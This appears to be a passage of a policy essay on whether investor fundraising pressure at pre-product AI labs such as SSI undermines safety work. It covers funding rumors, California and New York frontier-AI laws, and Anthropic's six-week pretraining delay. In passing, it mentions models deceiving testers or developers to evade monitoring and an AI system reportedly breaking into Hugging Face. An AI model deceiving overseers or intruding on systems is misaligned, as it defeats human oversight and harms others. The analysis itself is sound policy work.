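On August 25 Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which also owns shares in SSI, wrote that he had just received access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. He named neither the model nor its developer. iFeng inferred that it might be SSI's because an existing investor could plausibly get early access. Andrew Curran, an AI news commentator, added an unverified rumor that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its training ends.

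Those scattered remarks seemed to support one another partly because Sutskever had said in interviews that he wanted an AI that learns on the job, as a bright teenager does. Anyone who knew that would connect a rumor about continual learning with SSI. A rumor somebody had made up from the interviews would have sounded just as convincing.

The following day, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, went further, reporting that "it is estimated" that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards launching a product. The article listed SSI's backers, including Nvidia, Alphabet, Sequoia and Atreides, but did not say which of them were applying the pressure. It gave no source for the estimate and no example of an investor's request. This is the most direct report of refinancing pressure at SSI, but it gives too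 little evidence to establish that the pressure existed.

Some of the investors on the list also seem unlikely sources of pressure. Nvidia had examined SSI's research and invested only a month earlier, so it should have needed new proof of progress less than anyone. Alphabet sells competing models and wouldn't obviously gain from an SSI product. A venture fund that had waited since 2024 is a more likely source, but that is a guess about motives.

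Globes also reported that Baker expected the launch "by early next week". In iFeng's account of the podcast, Baker said only that it would be in August. The two reports are compatible, because Globes published its article on a Wednesday and August ended the following Monday. The more precise date may just restate Baker's earlier remark, so it shouldn't count as a second prediction unless Baker said something new.

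Globes supported its account of the technology with claims that did not come from SSI. In a post, a Toronto AI researcher described using an anonymous company's model that seemed to remember 15 years of the researcher's writing. Globes also cited unnamed experts who believed that SSI's model could change its own weights, the numbers that determine its answers, while reading a document.

August ended without a launch, and as of late November 2026 SSI appears not to have released any model. Baker may have been wrong, or SSI may have changed its plans. SSI had not publicly promised to release anything that month, so it didn't have to explain a delay.

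### Two readings of the SSI case

On one reading, SSI did what its founders had planned. They worked in private for two years until they had an idea worth testing on a bigger computer, then showed it to a company that could provide one. Investors got the quiet research they had paid for. SSI's silence after August fits this reading, since a lab under heavy pressure to show the public something would presumably have released a model by then, even a disappointing one.

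The critic would put more weight on what SSI gave up. It disclosed research it had kept from almost everyone when it needed more computing than it could otherwise afford. SSI then made an unusual public claim about its progress, and within weeks one of its investors told a podcast audience when to expect a model. On this reading, SSI's need for compute led to both the disclosure and the expectation of a release.

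The critic is probably right about the disclosure. If SSI had owned a large enough computer, it would have had little reason to let a chipmaker examine its research. But showing someone an existing result may take only a few days. Refinancing pressure matters much more if SSI also changed what it studied, or when, to have something to show.

An August release would have been weak evidence of that, because Sutskever already favored releasing AI in steps and, according to Marketing AI Institute, considered this an inherent part of any plan. A model ready in August would also have been mostly trained before the new chips arrived, so it can't have resulted from Nvidia's money. SSI could still have built it in the hope of attracting that money.

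Some evidence from inside the company could separate the two readings:

| Evidence | If investors paid for quiet research | If the need for compute changed the research |
|---|---|---|
| Computing records from before July 2026 | Experiments followed the existing plan | Chips moved to work that would impress an investor quickly |
| Order of events | SSI had its main result before it sought money | SSI decided to seek money, then looked for something to show |
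| Tests that Nvidia saw | Researchers had built them for their own use | Staff built them for the meetings |
| Terms of the deal | Few conditions after the money arrived | Payments or rights that depend on test scores or a release |
| The August date | An investor's guess, or a research plan that slipped | A promise to investors that changed the team's priorities |

Founders who expect to need a bigger computer in a year may choose experiments that will help them raise the money, long before they contact any investors, so it would be easy to misjudge when fundraising began to affect the research. But an experiment that convinces the researchers may also be the best one to show Nvidia, and in that case the need for money wouldn't have distorted their choice.

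The financial terms may come out if SSI ever lists its shares on a stock exchange, but companies rarely publish their computing records.

### How private disclosure changes the pressure

A lab that can show its work privately to a few investors has less need to impress the public. It doesn't have to release an unfinished model, compete on leaderboards or publish a method that others could copy. If those investors are experts, they may also accept evidence that would mean little to anyone else, such as an unexpected improvement in a small experiment. This can let the lab work on stranger ideas than it could if it had to win support with a public demo.

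Showing evidence in private does less to change what it has to be about. SSI's case for more money was that its research was worth scaling, which is a claim about capability. Nvidia, as a chipmaker, has a particular interest in such claims, because a method that improves with more computing will need more chips. If SSI had found that its approach was safe but got no better with scale, Nvidia would have had much less reason to invest.

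In the signal model, private access can reduce polishing or make it easier. An investor who chooses the tests and sees every failure can separate real progress from polish better than the public can, so the lab gains less by dressing up its results. If the lab chooses the tests, it needs to convince only a few people, and nobody else will find a mistake. The programmer who exposed HashHop's weakness could do so only because Magic had published the test.

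The mistake can also spread to later investors. Few of them will get the access that Nvidia had, but all of them know that Nvidia looked at the research and then invested. If they treat its decision as proof that the research is sound, Nvidia's judgement may influence the price of several rounds, even though it has its own commercial interests and may be the only investor that checked.

Outsiders know even less about safety. The July announcement describes SSI's goal as "a powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence", meaning one that reliably does what people intend, but gives no evidence of progress on alignment. Nvidia may have examined the alignment research closely or hardly at all. Globes was enthusiastic about the rumored model but acknowledged that SSI may not have made it safer.

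If the rumors about continual learning are true, a private inspection would also go out of date. A model that changes its weights as it learns may behave differently in December than it did when an investor tested it in July. iFeng notes that overly aggressive updates could unpredictably change a model's abilities, behavior and safety limits. Someone would have to keep testing such a model, and an investor that already owns shares in the lab has little reason to publish a bad result.

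## Whether the pressure reaches safety work

A lab can hurry to impress investors without neglecting safety. Fernhill, the hypothetical lab, might start a training run two months early, keep its safety researchers on the same work, and reach its next funding round with a tired team but a properly tested model. Fundraising makes the work less safe only if it changes what people do, for example if founders move staff and chips from safety to capabilities, cut testing short, show a risky result before anyone understands it, or hide a safety problem from investors.

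### Four ways it could happen

Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts such shifts of staff and chips, because people put more effort into work that is measured. The best-known example comes from OpenAI when it already had plenty of customers. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would study how to control AI much smarter than people. Both leaders left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Fortune reported that the team never got the computing power it was promised. Sutskever co-founded SSI in June 2024, and its plan to avoid product cycles addressed a real problem, though that problem had arisen at a company with products.

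Pre-product labs are hard to check for the same thing because they rarely publish how they divide their staff or chips. Even if they did, people could disagree about what the figures meant. Suppose Fernhill spends $7 million a month on computing, including $1.4 million for safety research. After its second round, it spends $17 million a month, including $2 million for safety. Safety's share has fallen from 20 percent to 12 percent, but the safety team has over 40 percent more computing than before, and it would have had none if the round had failed. The critic worries about the share, which matters most if safety problems get harder as models get bigger.

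Cutting safety tests short matters mostly just before a release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had reduced the time it gave safety testers from months to days, and people who spoke to the paper blamed competition. A lab without a product has no launch date to meet and no users to harm, but a skipped test could still matter if the lab uses its own models for research, as Discovery Loop does with the AI agents that improve its systems. Public accounts of these labs contain no clear example of testing cut short before a funding round, although founders would be unlikely to disclose one.

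Labs can show a risky result early by publishing it. Reflection and Thinking Machines both released models that anyone can download, and nobody can recall a downloaded model if a danger turns up later. Haste is therefore riskier than with a chatbot the company can switch off. There is no evidence that either lab tested its model too little. Magic's 2024 demos were premature, but the model was too weak for this to be dangerous.

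Withholding bad news is the hardest to detect. Laux's model, in which founders inflate interim results, would also apply to a safety problem that threatened the next funding round. Magic disclosed its failed training runs in 2026, but what it told investors about them before then isn't public. Investors would certainly want to hear about those failures because they concerned capabilities. They might never ask whether a model had tried to deceive its testers, in which case the founders wouldn't have to hide anything.

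### What labs without products publish about safety

Some of these labs have made public safety commitments. In July 2024, a month before it announced its funding round, Magic published a policy on preparing for highly capable AI. It promised that once its models passed 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it would introduce full tests for dangerous capabilities before developing the models much further. A high score would therefore help Magic raise money but also oblige it to slow down and test. Thinking Machines promised at its launch in February 2025 to share its methods for building safe systems and to help outside researchers with code and data.

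SSI and Ineffable Intelligence keep their research private and have published much less. Either may be doing excellent safety work. SSI says safety is its purpose, but outsiders can't compare what it does with what it promised.

Independent assessments don't fill the gap. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower protection. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, mainly chooses companies that have deployed the most capable models, guided by the Arena leaderboard. All nine have released models, and none is a pre-product lab.

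Some of the indicators wouldn't apply to a lab that has released nothing. A panel can't grade SSI on watermarks or on a chatbot's scores in public safety tests. It could still grade a lab's plan for controlling very capable AI, its monitoring of models in internal use, or its whistleblowing policy, and much of the institute's survey of companies covers such things. A blank answer would be hard to interpret, though. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor practice, and a secretive lab would probably get a low grade whatever it did in private.

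The grades run from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, so companies with customers differ a great deal in how they handle safety. It is therefore risky to compare pre-product labs with "labs with revenue" as a single group. If the institute gave SSI a D, for example, SSI would rank above Mistral and below Anthropic, but the grade wouldn't settle whether the lack of a product had helped.

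### Laws that depend on revenue

California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, puts its heaviest duties on companies with high revenue. The law, enacted in September 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

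Training a model of that size is expensive but well within reach of a lab with no revenue. An Nvidia H100 chip does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that comes to around $140 million. Fernhill could barely afford one such run from its $200 million seed round, but could manage it comfortably after raising another $500 million. It would then have these duties:

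| | Frontier developer with no revenue | Frontier developer with over $500m |
|---|---|---|
| Published plan for managing catastrophic risks | Not required | Required, with a review every year |
| Report on releasing a new model | Basic facts, such as languages and intended uses | Also summaries of risk assessments and outside evaluators' role |
| Catastrophic risks from internal use | No regular report | Regular summaries to the state's emergency office |
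| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 15 days |
| False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Staff who report serious dangers | Protected from retaliation | Protected, with an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalties under the law's main provisions | None | Up to $1m per violation |

A lab that releases nothing doesn't have to produce even the basic report. Giving someone a model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as a release under the law, so a private test by an investor probably wouldn't trigger the duty either. Such a lab must still report incidents, avoid misleading statements and comply with the protections for staff.

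Most reportable incidents involve death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. That could happen in a lab with no users. Fernhill would have to tell the state about it within 15 days, but the law wouldn't require it to tell investors.

The ban on misleading statements is more relevant to fundraising. If Fernhill's founders told investors that their model posed no catastrophic risk when they knew that it did, they would break the law. They could legally say nothing, because the ban doesn't require them to volunteer bad news. The state's attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties only from large developers, but an employee who suffers retaliation can sue a lab of any size. The staff protections may therefore be the strongest part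 of the law for a company like Fernhill.

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a plan for independent audits to meet opponents' concerns. They wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. Revenue is a reasonable way to identify such companies in most industries, but it works badly for labs funded by investors rather than sales. SSI has raised billions of dollars, but if it has no sales, it falls below the threshold just as a small startup does.

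Another company's revenue counts toward a developer's total only if one controls the other or a third party controls both. Google's revenue therefore makes Google DeepMind a large developer, but Nvidia's revenue wouldn't normally count toward SSI's total because Nvidia holds only a minority stake. When founders keep voting control to protect their research from investors, a rich investor's revenue also stays out of the calculation.

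Some labs may fall outside the law. Magic's latest model, which cost about $500,000, used far too little computing to reach the threshold. If more labs find such efficient methods, capable models will appear below the threshold. Ineffable plans to do without human data, so its models may not meet the law's definition, which requires training on "a broad data set".

New York briefly had a test that would have covered rich labs without revenue. Its RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, originally defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such training, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Fernhill's single $140 million run would have met that threshold. An amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to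 $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The governor signed the final version in March 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and again places the heaviest duties on large developers, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

California may still change which developers the heavier duties cover. By the same date, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions so that those duties apply to "well-resourced" developers. That description fits a lab with billions in the bank at least as well as one with $500 million in sales. The department must also consider whether outsiders can check which companies qualify. Spending on training would be hard for them to verify, but so is a private company's revenue. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi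 et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats the choice of companies as one of the main decisions still facing the state.

In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom recommended going further, with baseline safety standards for all AI developers and independent testing during training as well as before release. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation. The proposals aren't law yet, but if they are enacted without a revenue threshold, having no revenue would no longer exempt a lab from outside testing. The plan would also let the state limit AI systems' ability to design their own successors without human input, which could affect Discovery Loop long before it has a customer.

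### OpenAI and Anthropic when they needed money

The two best-known companies in the field each once had, at the same time, strong views on safety, little or no revenue and a need for much more computing. OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges. It later said it had received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. By 2017 its leaders believed they would need billions of dollars a year.

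Emails that OpenAI published in 2024, during a legal dispute with Musk, show that a demonstration started its search for money. In August 2017 an OpenAI system beat a leading professional at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote to the other founders that it was time for the next step and that "this is the triggering event". The founders discussed setting up a company but fell out over who would control it, and Musk left the board in 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

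OpenAI said at the time that building a product was the obvious way to cover its costs but would change its focus, so it planned to license some of its technology through Microsoft instead. Eleven months later, it launched its first commercial product, paid access to its language models. So a large investment from a single strategic investor let OpenAI operate without its own product for less than a year.

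OpenAI's desire for scale seems to have come from its founders, not its investors. The founders had concluded from their own research that progress depended on computing power, so they looked for investors. The investors did require a company that could pay them back, and Microsoft got a way to sell the results.

The clearest safety decision from this period also fits the critic's view poorly. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that produced unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. This caution didn't deter Microsoft, which invested five months later. Some critics suspected that the caution was partly publicity, because a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. If so, OpenAI was able to show a capability and be careful with it at the same time, which a lab can't always do.

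Several senior OpenAI staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021. By its own account, Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research but did not release it. Anthropic had just raised $580 million, and releasing Claude several months before OpenAI's ChatGPT appeared could have made it famous. This is good evidence for the founders' side of the argument, since a lab with plenty of cash and no product held back what would have impressed people most.

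Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, and its pitch to investors that spring plainly promised capability progress. TechCrunch, which obtained a copy, reported that Anthropic planned to build a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day and would need to spend $1 billion over 18 months. Anthropic also predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone else to catch up.

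Anthropic's founders had already argued, however, that they needed frontier models to learn how to make such models safe. They would probably have wanted the bigger model even with an endowment. In the pitch, they added a schedule and an argument for winning that investors could later hold them to. Anthropic's shift from restraint to ambition may reflect its need for more money, but ChatGPT succeeded in between, and the desire to keep up with a rival explains the shift just as well.

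### Whether a lab could stop for six weeks

In November 2026, Anthropic, which now has a great deal of revenue, delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Such a delay would be hard for Fernhill. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would use the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to other work, including alignment. The critic fears that fundraising moves people toward capabilities work instead.

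Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. StanislavKrym (2026) quoted the announcement in a post titled *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another answered such doubts by pointing to other costs, such as the reassigned researchers. Amodei himself called six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The reassignment of 100 people is better evidence that the company gave something up, since a pause in the normal cycle wouldn't require it.

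Another company with revenue, OpenAI, paused its own model training in the summer of 2026 after an AI system broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic, by contrast, said that no incident had prompted its delay, which makes it a closer match for what a cautious pre-product lab might want to do.

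Suppose Fernhill is in month 12 and its money runs out in month 20. A three-month training run will give it a result to show investors in month 15. A new round takes four months, so the founders must approach investors by month 16. If they delay the run by six weeks, the result arrives halfway through month 16 and leaves only three and a half months to raise the money. They would then have to start without the result, accept worse terms or cut spending. The same delay in month three would not have forced that choice.

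Anthropic's customers kept paying for its existing models during the delay, and Anthropic could use the idle chips to serve them or for other research. Fernhill would be able to use its idle chips only for other research. It would save some money by postponing a run if it rented chips by the month, but not if it had signed a three-year contract.

Fernhill would also have trouble convincing investors that it delayed a run for safety. Suppose one lab in ten delays a run for safety reasons, three in ten delay because the training isn't working, and all of them tell investors it was for safety. An investor who hears this explanation should think it has only a 25 percent chance of being true. Anthropic already sells models it has trained, so investors have less reason to suspect that its delay hides a failure. A lab without products could let an expert confirm the reason in private, but it would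 have to reveal more of its research.

A pre-product lab could prepare for this by telling investors at the start that it might stop for safety, raising a few extra months of money for the purpose, and keeping milestone dates out of the contract. SSI may already have the freedom to stop. August 2026 passed without its rumored release, soon after Nvidia's investment, and it faced no visible penalty. That fits the view that a lab can wait just after a funding round, although nobody outside SSI knows whether it delayed anything.

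Labs with revenue arguably face stronger pressure than labs without products. Private investors set a new price every year or two, but customers can leave in any month, and a rival's better model can affect sales within weeks. If a company is publicly traded, the market also prices it every day. Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, describes AI companies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) as racing to win market share and attract investors' cash. Anthropic had just reported two profitable quarters and was preparing to list its shares, and Karpf noted in a newsletter about the article that Amodei's worries hadn't led the company to delay the listing.

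The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached agreed danger levels. Some cited what competitors were doing. All four have customers and enough money to delay fundraising, so the need for another round can't be the main reason. Rivalry and sales must therefore be able to weaken a safety commitment even when a company isn't short of money.

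Amodei partly agrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that commercial incentives can drive "a race to the bottom". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argued that the market can also reward caution, because job candidates who choose Anthropic for its safety practices tell the companies they turn down, and customers sometimes have a similar effect. He said Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who follows the company closely, replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't.

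For most of a funding cycle, customers probably put more pressure on a company than private investors do. But customers also provide the income that lets a company resist that pressure for six weeks, and a lab without products has no such income when its money is running out. More of the documented failures are at companies with customers, partly because journalists, former employees and graders pay more attention to those companies. If SSI or Ineffable cut its safety work to prepare for a round, or delayed a training run to protect that work, the public would be unlikely to hear about it.
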